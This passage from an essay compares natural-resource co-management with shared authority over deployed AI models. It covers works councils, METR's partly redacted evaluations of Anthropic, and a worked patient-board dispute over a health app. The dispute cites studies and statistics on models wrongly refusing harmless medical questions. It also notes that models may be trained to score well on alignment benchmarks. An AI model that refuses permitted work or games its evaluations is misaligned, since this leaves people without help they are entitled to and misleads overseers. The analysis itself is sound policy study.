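Amsterdam both developed and deployed Smart Check, so when claimants objected to the use of age, the city's data scientists could remove it and retrain the model. The claimants influenced what went into the model even though their position was weak.

German works councils have far more power, but only over the employer, which usually buys its AI from someone else. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, 61 percent of the workplaces worked closely with specialised software companies. A council can insist that the employer switch off a log, delete records after a month or keep a feature away from managers. It can also ask for documents, but an employer that rents a general-purpose model has few that explain how the developer trained it. Such a model also has no list of 15 variables from which a council could have one removed.

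In the housing company, the clerks could win a binding rule that nobody may use the log to compare them. The tenants whose questions are logged would have no part in the negotiation, since the Act protects employees. The clerks' right over monitoring also would not cover the model's answers about eviction notices, even if the clerks could see that those answers were wrong.

Neither the works councils nor the claimants had any power over how a company such as OpenAI trains a general-purpose model. The companies' own public input exercises addressed the developer's rules but gave participants no binding right. Works councils might still put indirect pressure on developers. If enough of them refused a product that logs each employee's questions, its maker would have a commercial reason to let customers turn the logging off. Works councils would find it harder to bargain this way over a change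 in the model's training, which the housing company could not reverse itself.

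## What the cases share, and how an AI model differs from a fish stock

A works council and a committee on mountain sheep both give people a part in decisions, but they give them very different amounts of power. Much of the difference lies in what happens when the two sides disagree. The table compares the cases on this and five other points, with separate rows for the works councils and the Amsterdam claimants because their powers differed so much.

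| Case | Source of the community's right | Who proposes | Who can overrule, and with what reasons | Who measures | Deadlock rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington salmon | Treaties, enforced by a federal court | State and tribes together | A court; neither side alone | Biologists on both sides | Outside chair for technical disputes, court for policy | Each side employs its own experts |
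| Alaskan bowheads | Agreement with NOAA, within international limits | Whalers and NOAA | NOAA, after consulting the whalers; the IWC votes on the outer limits | The borough, with outside review | None for the yearly number | Borough, whalers, NOAA, oil industry |
| Hudson Bay polar bears | Treaty with constitutional protection | Wildlife board | Minister, who must give her real reasons in writing | Government surveyors; the board commissions interviews | The minister's number stands | Governments for surveys; each side for its own lawyers |
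| Yukon sheep | None, only committee seats | Committee, through a territorial board | Minister, with a written answer | Government biologists | Hunting goes on as before | Government, for surveys |
| Lake Victoria | Government rules | Government; units for local bylaws | Government; Uganda's president suspended the units, citing corruption | Units keep catch records | Government decides | European Union until 2008, then local fees |
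| Rules for commercial chatbots | None, only the company's invitation | Participants and company | Company, with no duty to give reasons | Company | Company decides | Company |
| Te Hiku Media | Possession of the recordings, and contracts | Te Hiku | Nobody, for its own data | Te Hiku's language specialists | Te Hiku refuses access | Te Hiku, with some government money |
| German works councils | Statute | Employer | Conciliation board; a court if the board exceeds its powers | Employer; the council can bring in an expert | Binding vote with an independent chair | Employer |
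| Amsterdam claimants | City rules, later withdrawn | City | City | City | City decides | City |

### What goes with influence

The deadlock column predicts the outcomes best. Where the more powerful side decides once talks fail, it mostly got its way on the main question. The minister replaced the board's figure of 28 bears with 23, Anthropic left out nearly all of the public's new principles, and Amsterdam ran its pilot despite the claimants' objections. Washington's tribes and Germany's works councils can hold out because they can take a dispute to someone else.

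Legal rights protect co-managers' influence less than one might expect, and a right to take part in a decision is worth much less than a right to make it. The polar bear board's powers have constitutional protection, but the treaty that grants them also gives the minister the final decision. Uganda's president suspended Lake Victoria's units even though they also had a basis in law.

The bowhead whalers are an exception to this pattern. They had no court ruling, and they still have no rule for resolving a deadlock over the yearly number of strikes, yet they gained far more than the Inuit of Nunavik did. They had their own organisation, a local government that could pay for research, and a claim that hydrophones could test. Their opponent had also already accepted that the hunt should depend on the size of the population. Good evidence can partly substitute for a right, but only if the side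 in power has agreed beforehand to act on it.

The communities that did their own measuring (the tribes, the whalers and Te Hiku) could catch errors that the other side had missed or would have tolerated. Most works councils have never used their right to a paid expert, so such a right does not ensure that a group will have expertise.

Whether a funder can stop paying seems to matter more than who the funder is. German law requires employers to pay for the conciliation board, even though it may rule against them. NOAA funds the whalers' commission only when money is available, and Lake Victoria's units declined after their donor left.

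Groups that could only advise sometimes got what they wanted too. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, as the claimants had asked, and in 2024 the Yukon closed one area to sheep hunting, as the Kluane First Nation had asked. Both authorities acted only after their own figures supported the request, so it is hard to tell how much the advice contributed.

The nine arrangements behind these patterns are not a random sample, and their helpful features tend to occur together. The tribes have a treaty, a court, biologists and fifty years of practice, so nobody can say which matters most. Influence over decisions also does not guarantee good results, since the salmon kept declining even though the tribes had a say.

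### Is a model a commons at all?

Ostrom's principles come from the study of common-pool resources, but a commercial AI model is not a common-pool resource. The developer can close a user's account at once, and a tenant who asks the model about an eviction notice does not reduce her neighbour's ability to use it. A commercial model therefore doesn't have the basic problem of an open fishery, where everyone has a reason to take too much.

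Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that commons theory applies anyway. This taxonomy, published in June, divides what goes into AI into five layers:

- data;
- compute, meaning chips and data centres;
- models;
- knowledge and evaluation, such as benchmarks and documentation;
- energy.

The taxonomy records which of Ostrom's eight principles an institution puts into practice at each of five layers, which gives 40 combinations. Chips and electricity are scarce. For data and models, the taxonomy uses an argument from a 2007 book edited by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but it takes people's limited time to check, document and host it and to defend its licence. A neglected benchmark also becomes useless as its questions leak into developers' training data.

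Other writers see the depletion in the public writing, pictures and code that models learn from. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that these shared resources can suffer from undersupply and pollution. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian et al., 2025) objects that developers tend to treat them as inexhaustible. For example, if programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting on a forum, the forum may have fewer new answers for people and future models to learn from.

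This is a good argument for giving writers and programmers a say over training data. It does little for the tenants, whose complaint is about the answers they get. The case for sharing authority with them has to rest on who bears the consequences of a decision, not on overuse. German law already gives works councils a say on this basis over software that could monitor staff, even though monitoring doesn't deplete the software. Because use doesn't deplete an AI model either, the overuse argument for co-managing it fails, but the argument based on consequences still applies.

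Bargaining over an AI model is harder than bargaining over fish. Washington's managers can divide 60,000 salmon in half, but an agency's model either comments on whether a notice is valid or it doesn't. The two sides would have to trade one decision for another, or agree on different settings for different services. Scarcity also gave the state and the tribes a reason to settle in 2016, because neither could fish without an agreement, whereas a developer whose model is already in use loses nothing by waiting.

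Ownership is a more serious difference, since no government made the salmon, but a company did make the model. Garrido-Merchán's definition of a commons excludes anything under unilateral private control, so it would exclude ChatGPT and Claude. Its examples are mostly alternatives to them:

- data cooperatives, whose members pool their personal data and share the proceeds;
- groups of hospitals that train a model together without exchanging patient records;
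- BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that a scientific collaboration built on a public supercomputer.

Most of these are closer to self-management than to co-management, so the taxonomy is a better guide to what Te Hiku did than to what tenants could ask of a commercial developer. Its main finding is that a community that controls only one layer remains vulnerable at the others. A data cooperative, for example, may have no chips to train on. Te Hiku fits this finding well because it owns its recordings but relies on Nvidia's software.

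The evidence is thin for the second half of the finding, that institutions covering several layers last. The ratings behind it are the author's judgement, which the paper calls "a map, not a measurement". BLOOM is four years old, whereas some of the arrangements Ostrom studied had lasted for centuries.

Private ownership does not rule out shared authority. A German employer owns its software, but a statute limits how the employer may use it. Ownership mainly determines where a community's right can come from. The tribes could base their claim on having used the fishing grounds before the state existed, but the tenants would need a law or a contract.

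Developers are unlikely to offer such a contract unprompted. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. Companies exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, and a community board might criticise them in public or attract regulators. Technology companies have also denied liability for how people use their products, and a company that does not pay for harm has less reason to work with the people it harms.

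Liability also gives developers a reason to keep control, though, and both effects are probably real. A developer that had to pay for bad advice would want to hear about it early but would not want anyone else to decide how to respond. Liability alone would then improve consultation without leading developers to share authority.

### Rules borrowed from Ostrom

Some researchers apply Ostrom's principles to AI inside organisations instead of treating the model as a commons. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) rewrites all eight principles for companies that use AI and adds three more, on transparency, alignment with the organisation's goals, and controlled experiments. For instance, the principle on boundaries becomes a clear division of responsibility between people and AI systems, and the one on settling disputes includes a power for humans to override the system.

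The principle on penalties applies less well to AI. In Harré's version, Ostrom's graduated penalties range from mildly correcting an AI system to switching it off, so they fall on the software, whereas in a fishery they fall on the crew that broke the rule. If the housing agency ignored an agreement with its tenants, someone could correct the model without penalizing the agency.

Garrido-Merchán rates graduated penalties among the least developed parts of commons-governed AI, because most arrangements can only expel a member or do nothing. The catch debts in Washington's salmon plan are a useful middle course, since they impose a meaningful penalty without ending the partnership.

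Harré also recommends many overlapping bodies that try out different rules. They should find workable rules sooner, and Harré expects them to be harder to capture because the power to block decisions is spread out. Lake Victoria gives reason to doubt the second claim. Uganda alone had about 400 beach units there, and local boat owners could take them over one at a time. But the units could not block the fishing rules, so their experience does not fully test Harré's claim.

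### Scattered groups and a model for everyone

Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries, which are hard to draw even in fisheries, as the tribes' disputes over fishing grounds show. They are harder to draw for a general-purpose model, because the people it affects share no place or occupation, and one person can belong to several affected groups. For example, a clerk at the housing agency may also be its tenant and a patient at a clinic that uses the same model.

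Suresh and colleagues studied what this does to participation. They reviewed four ways in which developers and researchers had gathered outside views:

- paying contractors to rank a model's answers;
- asking people to propose or vote on rules, as Anthropic did in 2023;
- red teaming, in which experts try to make a model fail;
- working with one field or group, such as maternal health workers.

The reviewers placed each method on a four-step scale, from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, and rated who took part separately from what participants could change. Several methods did fairly well on who took part, but nearly all stayed at consultation on what participants could change, because the developer decided what to do with the results. They singled out UbuntuAI, a project still at an exploratory stage, in which African artists would build a shared collection of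 their work and be paid when others license it.

Suresh and colleagues conclude from this that there is a "participatory ceiling" on what communities can achieve by trying to influence a general-purpose model directly. One cause is that a few companies control the models. The other is that a general-purpose model needs rules that suit every use, which leaves little room for what people know about their own situations. In their example, a schoolteacher has to say whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The same teacher could say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom. The need for general rules would remain even if a government or an open-source community ran the model.

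The review is good evidence that participation had been weak up to 2024, but weaker evidence that participation is inherently limited, because the researchers chose their examples for relevance and graded them by judgement. Some groups also want the same thing from a model wherever they are. The one principle Anthropic took from its public vote, on being accessible to people with disabilities, requires little local knowledge. But whether a model should comment on an eviction notice depends on the local law, the agency, and whether a tenant can get a lawyer.

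Suresh and colleagues propose dividing the work among three layers, which they name after parts of a floor:

| Layer | What it contains | Who would have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | Mainly the developer, which should respond to demands from the other layers |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care | Unions, non-profits, local governments, patient groups |
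| Surface | One tool in one place | The people that tool affects |

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. Patient groups would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, adapt a speech model to them, and list the errors that would do the most harm. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to use the software, without having to repeat the basic tests. This is much like Ostrom's eighth principle, of small local bodies nested inside larger ones.

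The middle layer could also put pressure on developers. Suresh and colleagues suggest that journalists, who are too weak individually to change how a developer uses their work, could assert their copyright together through a union and negotiate a licence with continuing payments. The tribes of western Washington gained something similar when they founded a joint commission.

All of these examples are hypothetical, although the researchers discussed each with someone who knew the field. They show how people could divide authority, but not whether anyone would pay for it or whether a developer would listen. They also suggest that agreements are better made with organizations like the housing agency than with the developer of a general-purpose model. Co-management between one community and such a developer would probably fail because the community's members are scattered. This is a much smaller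 problem at the housing agency, which has a list of its tenants.

### New versions, and people who leave

A fish stock changes from year to year, and a model can change faster. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 1 September, twelve weeks later, METR (2026) published its findings on the next version, Mythos 5.1. If a developer kept up that pace, it would release about 13 versions during the three years of a sheep committee:

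156 weeks ÷ 12 weeks = 13 versions

In the nearly five years of the polar bear lawsuit, it would release about 21.

The pace also makes outsiders more dependent on the developer. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A tenants' panel with less money and skill would depend on the developer even more.

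Slow procedures like the polar bear board's would therefore fail, but the salmon managers, who make estimates mid-season and issue temporary rulings, already work at close to the necessary speed. An agreement about a model could likewise specify which answers count as wrong and how to test for them, and require the same test for every new version. Frequent updates limit what the parties can usefully agree on, but a well-designed agreement can largely deal with them.

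Chatbot users can also switch to another chatbot, whereas Kluane hunters had no substitute for the Ruby Range. This competition probably does more than any survey to make developers pay attention to what their customers want. It helps the tenants much less, because the agency is the customer. A tenant who dislikes the service can stop asking it questions, but the agency may keep using it to draft her letters.

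Leaving is also a weaker power than giving instructions. Garrido-Merchán makes this point about data trusts, in which people hand control of their data to a trustee who must act in their interest. They have more say if they can direct the trustee than if they can only leave. Switching also creates a problem for agreements. The agency could escape a promise about one model by buying a different one, so the promise would have to bind the agency whichever model it used.

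Open-weight models are the hardest case because no later agreement can cover every downloaded copy, as the dispute over Whisper showed. Garrido-Merchán is right that open weights alone don't make a commons. Anyone may take a copy, but nobody has to follow common rules or help with the upkeep, so open weights are more like an open fishery than a managed one.

This defeats any agreement that depends on the developer's continuing control. An agreement with an agency or an employer can still work, because people can find and sue that organization whatever model it runs. An open copy even has an advantage, because an agency that runs its own can keep the version its tenants have tested, and nobody else can update it. Such agreements can't cover people who use open models in private, including those who mean harm, and only a state could do anything about them.

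### What an outsider was allowed to publish

Joint decisions need facts that both sides can check. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access covered data on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, internal forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

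The public cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

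These terms were better than earlier ones. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft of the summary and Anthropic could edit it. The terms for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), let Anthropic redact any part or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, which is to its credit, but readers of that review had to rely on its restraint.

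Access to the private evidence changed the conclusion. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

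Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Publishing a full account of how to speed up AI research might well speed up Anthropic's competitors, which would worsen the danger METR was studying.

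The drawback is that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before the November report. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

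Washington's salmon plan gives both sides the same data at the same time, and the IWC's scientists can examine how the borough counts whales. METR, by contrast, saw the evidence but could not pass it on, so other experts cannot repeat its analysis. It was still better off than the polar bear board, which did not know that officials had doubts about its study. The right to tell readers that something is missing, and whether it matters, is modest and easy to grant, and would be worth including in any agreement with a developer.

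A tenants' association is unlikely to get the access METR had, but it would not need most of it. METR was investigating research inside a company, and nobody outside can recreate that evidence. A deployed model's behaviour is easier to observe. Anyone with access to the housing agency's service can put test questions to it, and the agency can look up what the model told people last month. The main obstacle to using those records is the tenants' privacy. Unequal access to facts is therefore a strong reason to doubt that communities could share decisions about training, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could share decisions about a single service.

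Cotra notes that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on them. Fishery and wildlife managers don't have this problem, because nobody trains the animals they count. Tenants would be safer with questions the developer had not seen, or with a random sample of real conversations.

### Disputes that no count can settle

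Many arguments about a model's behaviour are about values, such as how blunt it should be or whose interests come first when they conflict. Measurement cannot resolve these arguments. Wildlife managers also face disputes about values, and more often than the bowhead story suggests. One example is the Inuit objection to a fixed sex ratio for hunted bears.

Counting can still make the choice clearer. Amsterdam could not determine from its fairness figures which kind of error was worst, but without the figures it might not have known that it had to choose.

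Developers have sometimes avoided contested questions. Suresh and colleagues criticise Anthropic for dropping the most contested proposals from its public vote. The participants had not agreed on them, but the trained model will still favour one side when a user raises such a question. Leaving the question out of the principles therefore lets whoever chooses the rest of the training decide which side that is.

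Value disputes therefore limit what joint fact-finding can do and make the deadlock rule more important. German conciliation boards routinely decide such disputes. A board can settle how closely an employer may fairly watch its clerks, which no measurement can establish, by a vote that binds both sides.

When a community regards something as its own to give or refuse, the right to withhold it is better than half the seats on a board that decides by vote. Te Hiku, for example, would not let an outside chair decide whether a company may have its elders' recordings, and it is hard to see why it should.

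## A worked agreement for sharing authority over a deployed model

In an invented dispute, a public health service uses a commercial AI model to advise patients through its app, and a patients' organisation complains that the model wrongly refuses to answer questions about medicines. This is a harder test of shared authority than the housing agency's eviction notices, because both answers and refusals can harm patients.

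Real health services are moving in this direction. AI in Britain's NHS App will direct patients to family doctors, pharmacies or emergency departments and reach 200,000 people in its first year, according to Stan's *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (2026). Health leaders have questioned the evidence for this use of AI.

### Who decides what

The invented dispute has four parties:

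- The developer sells access to the model to many customers.
- The health service, as deployer, writes the app's instructions and stores the conversations.
- The affected community is everyone who relies on the app for advice about medicines, including people who ask on behalf of a relative. The patients' organisation speaks for some of them.
- The state acts through its legislature, its medicines regulator and its courts.

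The health service and the patients set up a joint board and divide the decisions like this:

| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Developer | How to build and train the model; safeguards for all customers against help with serious crimes; when to release a new version |
| State | Which advice only a licensed professional may give; the highest permitted rate of dangerous answers; privacy and equal treatment; when to shut the app down |
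| Joint board | The app's instructions on medicines; what counts as a wrongful refusal and how to measure it; how many wrongful refusals are acceptable within the state's limits; whether the app may switch to a new version |

The agreement mostly gives authority over each decision to whoever has practical control of it. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a similar rule for hospitals, under which doctors would answer for each clinical judgement, institutions for local checks and monitoring, and developers for the design of the model. Some training decisions would also be poorly suited to a vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that draws on how blockchain communities govern themselves, counts low-level choices, such as the number of layers in a model, among them.

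Existing projects follow much the same pattern. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects that gave affected people some influence over an AI system, most often over defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less often over development or training. This may only show where developers are willing to share influence.

The board can still ask the developer to change the model's training, and the developer can refuse if it gives its reasons. The board therefore decides some matters and only advises on others, as a committee at Waza National Park in Cameroon does. IIED's *Sharing Power*, a handbook on co-management, describes how the park's conservation service resisted giving up authority over land from which the state had removed several villages. After months of negotiation, the parties created the committee, in which villagers and herders hold 15 of the 23 votes.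 It advises on the park and fully manages the zone around it.

### The terms

| Subject | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Four for patients, four for the health service, and a chair from a list that both approved; the developer attends without a vote | German conciliation boards, and the list of chairs in Washington's salmon plan |
| Patient members | Patients elect two by secret ballot, and the service draws two by lot from the app's users | Lake Victoria, where crews voted in front of their employers, and the random sample in Anthropic's public vote |
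| Money | The service pays three years' costs in advance, including an expert whom the patients choose | German works councils, and the bowhead whalers' uncertain funding as a warning |
| Records | Both sides get the same conversations at the same time, without names | Washington salmon |
| Reasons | Anyone who refuses a proposal gives the real reasons in writing within 14 days | Hudson Bay polar bears |
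| Disputed facts | The two sides review a random sample together | Alaskan bowheads |
| Until a decision | The app passes refused questions about medicines to a pharmacist | Yukon sheep, where hunting went on while proof was lacking |
| Deadlock | Members vote without the chair, discuss a tie, then vote again with the chair; the result is binding | German conciliation boards |
| Review | After 18 months, but the terms stay in force until the parties replace them | The expiry date in the salmon plan, and German works agreements |

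The reasons have to be in writing because a court cannot review them otherwise. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, spent four years on competitive procurement, an ethical review and two evaluations for a child welfare model, and described the process as responsible AI governance. But *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that the official documents never record the county receiving, considering or rejecting input from affected families, even though researchers had documented that input.

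### Running the dispute

The patients' organisation has surveyed 500 members who asked the app about medicines, and 155 of them (31 percent) say it wrongly refused to answer at least one question. The developer has tested the model on 2,000 questions and found that it wrongly refused to answer 60 of them (3 percent).

1. On day 1 the patient members propose new instructions that would let the model answer ordinary questions about doses, side effects and combinations of medicines.
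2. By day 14 the health service refuses. It cites the risk of overdoses and adds that it distrusts the survey, because people whom the app had refused were more likely to reply. Canadian officials kept a similar doubt from the polar bear board, but here the patients learn of it in time to respond.
3. By day 21 the two sides agree on definitions. A conversation is relevant if the patient asks something about a medicine that a pharmacist could properly answer in writing. A refusal is wrongful if the patient leaves without that answer.
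4. By day 42 two pharmacists, one chosen by each side, have read a random sample of 1,000 relevant conversations from the past three months. They mark the wrongful refusals separately, and a third pharmacist settles any disagreements. They find 80.

The estimate and its margin of error are:

share wrongly refused = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8 percent

standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0086

margin at 95 percent confidence = 1.96 × 0.0086 = 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points

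The true share is therefore probably between 6.3 and 9.7 percent. If the two sides drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true share. With only 100 conversations and 8 wrongful refusals, the margin would have been 5.3 points, and the range of 2.7 to 13.3 percent would have been too wide to rule out the developer's 3 percent.

The margin covers only sampling error, and the pharmacists could also have misjudged some conversations. Suppose they disagreed about 15 of the 80. If the third pharmacist had decided all 15 the other way, the result would have been 6.5 percent, still more than twice the developer's figure.

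The survey now looks less exaggerated, because it counted people while the developer's test counted questions. If each member asked five questions and the model wrongly refused 8 percent of them independently, the share of members with at least one wrongful refusal would be:

1 − 0.92⁵ = 34 percent

If the refusal rate is 3 percent, the same calculation gives 14 percent. The survey's 31 percent is much closer to the figure implied by the joint sample, though the service's objection to how members selected themselves was still fair.

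The developer could have got 3 percent without cheating, because its test used single questions and counted only outright refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, also counts answers that steer the user to another subject, and it criticises existing tests for usually covering only one exchange. Alarming words may matter too. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical models, includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. A daughter caring for a dying parent might well ask something similar after several messages about pain.

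Real refusal rates vary too widely for 8 percent to be a forecast. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. The highest overall refusal rate was 0.44 percent, for GPT-4o, but the study counted only explicit refusals that contained no useful information. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a robotic health attendant and found that they refused an average of 11.9 percent of harmless instructions.

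### How many wrongful refusals are too many?

Both sides now accept the figure of 8 percent, but they cannot decide from it alone what the app should do, because some refusals protect people. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) warns that a dangerous request can look like an ordinary consultation, and it lists secret poisoning among the risks. More permissive instructions would help honest patients, but they would occasionally help someone who means harm or give a confused patient a dangerous answer.

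The board has the service replay stored questions to the model under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 | Dangerous answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 1 |
| Answer from the official patient leaflet | 40 | 2 |
| Answer all questions about medicines | 15 | 6 |

Dangerous answers are rare, so they need a larger test. To estimate a rate of 2 in 1,000 to within 1 in 1,000, the board needs about 7,700 questions for each set of instructions:

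1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 7,700

The state's limit in this example is 3 dangerous answers per 1,000, which rules out the most permissive instructions. Moving from the current instructions to the leaflet would prevent 40 wrongful refusals for each additional dangerous answer. No sample can show whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on how badly a refusal hurts someone who cannot reach a pharmacist and on how much risk patients are entitled to accept for themselves and others.

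The patients vote for the leaflet and the service votes for the current instructions. They discuss the tie for a week, and then the chair votes with the patients, on condition that the app sends questions about the riskiest medicines to a pharmacist. The new instructions take effect on day 63. Nine weeks is a long wait for a patient in pain, so the interim rule matters. It is still shorter than the 12 weeks between METR's reports on two recent versions of Anthropic's Mythos model.

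The board also asks the developer for a model that refuses fewer harmless instructions and obeys fewer harmful ones. This may be possible. Across the 72 models in the robot study, the researchers found no significant correlation between the two errors, and some models were safe without being overcautious. But comparing different models does not show what happens when one model gets looser instructions, so the board still had to choose.

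### An urgent safety fix

The most serious objection to sharing authority over a medical model is that even a good procedure takes time, and the developer's engineers are the ones who can fix a fault. Suppose the developer discovers one night that an update has made the model confuse two strengths of a children's medicine. A child could die if the developer had to wait for a board meeting before fixing it.

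The agreement therefore lets the developer, the health service or the regulator restrict the app immediately. Whoever does so must tell the board within 24 hours what harm the restriction is meant to prevent. The restriction lapses after 14 days unless the board extends it. Like a ruling that Washington's salmon managers make during the season, it sets no precedent. Outside review can also be fast. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions about individual posts, has an expedited procedure for urgent cases (Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).

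A company could still call any convenient change an emergency. The OECD site's essay on community control, *stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, notes that it is hard to tell truly urgent decisions from those that only seem urgent to engineers. Because of the 14-day limit, the health service would gain little from a false emergency. The limit works less well against the developer, which can change the model for all its customers, and the board cannot reverse that change. The board could only return to the previous version, if that is safe and still available, or send the affected questions to pharmacists.

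A model's refusal to answer can also be an emergency. If an update stopped the model from telling people what to do after an accidental overdose, two patient members could require the service to connect those people to a human adviser the same day.

### A captured board

Suppose a drug manufacturer funds the campaigns of two candidates from a patient group for one disease. They win both elected seats and propose that the app mention the manufacturer's new medicine whenever someone asks about that disease. A critic could say that the agreement created this problem, because there is far more reason to capture a vote over what millions of patients read than a survey that a company can ignore. If the proposal passed, the health service could claim that patients had approved the advertising.

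The two members need five of the eight ordinary votes to pass it, or four and the chair's. The members chosen by lot owe the manufacturer nothing, but they may know little about medicines and defer to whoever sounds most confident, so the patients' expert briefs them first. Candidates must disclose who funds them. Any two members can call a meeting, and the board publishes its accounts, because chairpersons on the Kenyan beaches avoided both meetings and questions about money.

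The chair is the weakest point, since the chair's vote settles every tie. The agreement therefore requires a chair to be drawn by lot from the approved list for each dispute, so that nobody knows in advance whom to influence. Capture is still possible, but if the health service decided alone, the manufacturer would lobby it instead, probably with less publicity.

Capture can also come from the health service managers, who know the system better than the patients do and meet one another every day. Four patients who meet once a month may end up approving whatever the managers bring them, which is another reason to pay for the patients' expert.

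### A request that harms outsiders

Many of the app's users look after relatives with dementia. These exhausted carers ask for full answers about using sedatives to keep a relative quiet at night, without being asked whether a doctor prescribed the drugs. All four patient members support the request. The relatives who would be given the sedatives do not use the app, and nobody on the board represents them.

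This case shows a weakness in co-management itself. It gives power to people organised enough to get a seat, who may use it against people who are not, whereas a regulator at least has a duty to everyone.

The state's limits exist for cases like this. A rule that only licensed professionals may advise on sedating another adult would block the request however the board voted. For harms that no existing rule covers, the board must publish each decision 14 days before it takes effect, with an estimate of who it might harm. During that time anyone, such as a dementia charity, can ask the regulator to suspend the decision.

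State limits can be unfair, as Washington's ban on steelhead nets was to tribal fishers. A regulator that blocks the board must therefore give its real reasons in writing, and the board can challenge them in court. The patients would sometimes lose to the regulator, and they should when the risk falls on other people.

Minorities among the patients need a different protection, because a good average can hide them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sampled conversations were in minority languages:

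| Conversations | Number | Wrongful refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 900 | 63 | 7% |
| Minority languages | 100 | 17 | 17% |

The margin of error for the smaller group is about 7.4 points, so its rate is probably between 10 and 24 percent, clearly worse than the majority's. Real models can show such gaps. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German but refused 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu. The board's limit on wrongful refusals should therefore apply separately to each group large enough to measure. For a language with only five conversations in the sample, reviewers would have to read individual complaints instead.

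### Existing boards and proposals

Unions have come closest to an agreement like this. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, unions representing about 62,000 employees negotiated a national AI task force of five labour and five management members. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed more than 150 hours of the talks for *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. The task force will hear about planned AI systems and recommend how to introduce them, but its terms give it no power to block a system and no rule for breaking a tie.

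The central argument at Kaiser was about when to involve the union. Union members wanted to help define the problem that a tool was supposed to solve. Some managers thought the start of implementation planning was more realistic, and one feared that promising involvement from "inception" would lead to endless grievances. The final text leaves the timing fairly open. Few of the managers at the table chose technology themselves, which led some union members to wonder who did.

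The AI terms survived two work stoppages and the end of national bargaining, and became part of the local contracts in March 2026. Kochan and colleagues published their report that July, too soon to judge what the task force would achieve.

Other unions have won anything from a veto to a right to complain:

- Mission Hospital in North Carolina may not use AI without the nurses' approval under a 2024 contract, according to their union (Healthcare Brew).
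- Nurses at one New York hospital won the right to review AI tools before deployment (Interlochen Public Radio (2026)).
- Pennsylvania signed a binding letter with a union for nearly 10,000 state employees that set up a joint group on generative AI (Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reports that it used caseworkers' suggestions to improve its website for benefit applications.
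- At Harvard, the university may use AI "in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns for discussion (Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Patients have much less influence than health workers. In a survey of 36 American medical research centres, 94 percent involved senior leaders in decisions about generative AI, but patients and community representatives took part far less often (*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*). *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* points out that researchers have mostly studied patients as advisers on design and paid little attention to their role in overseeing systems already in use. It argues that a body should have a defined duty to receive patients' views and act on them.

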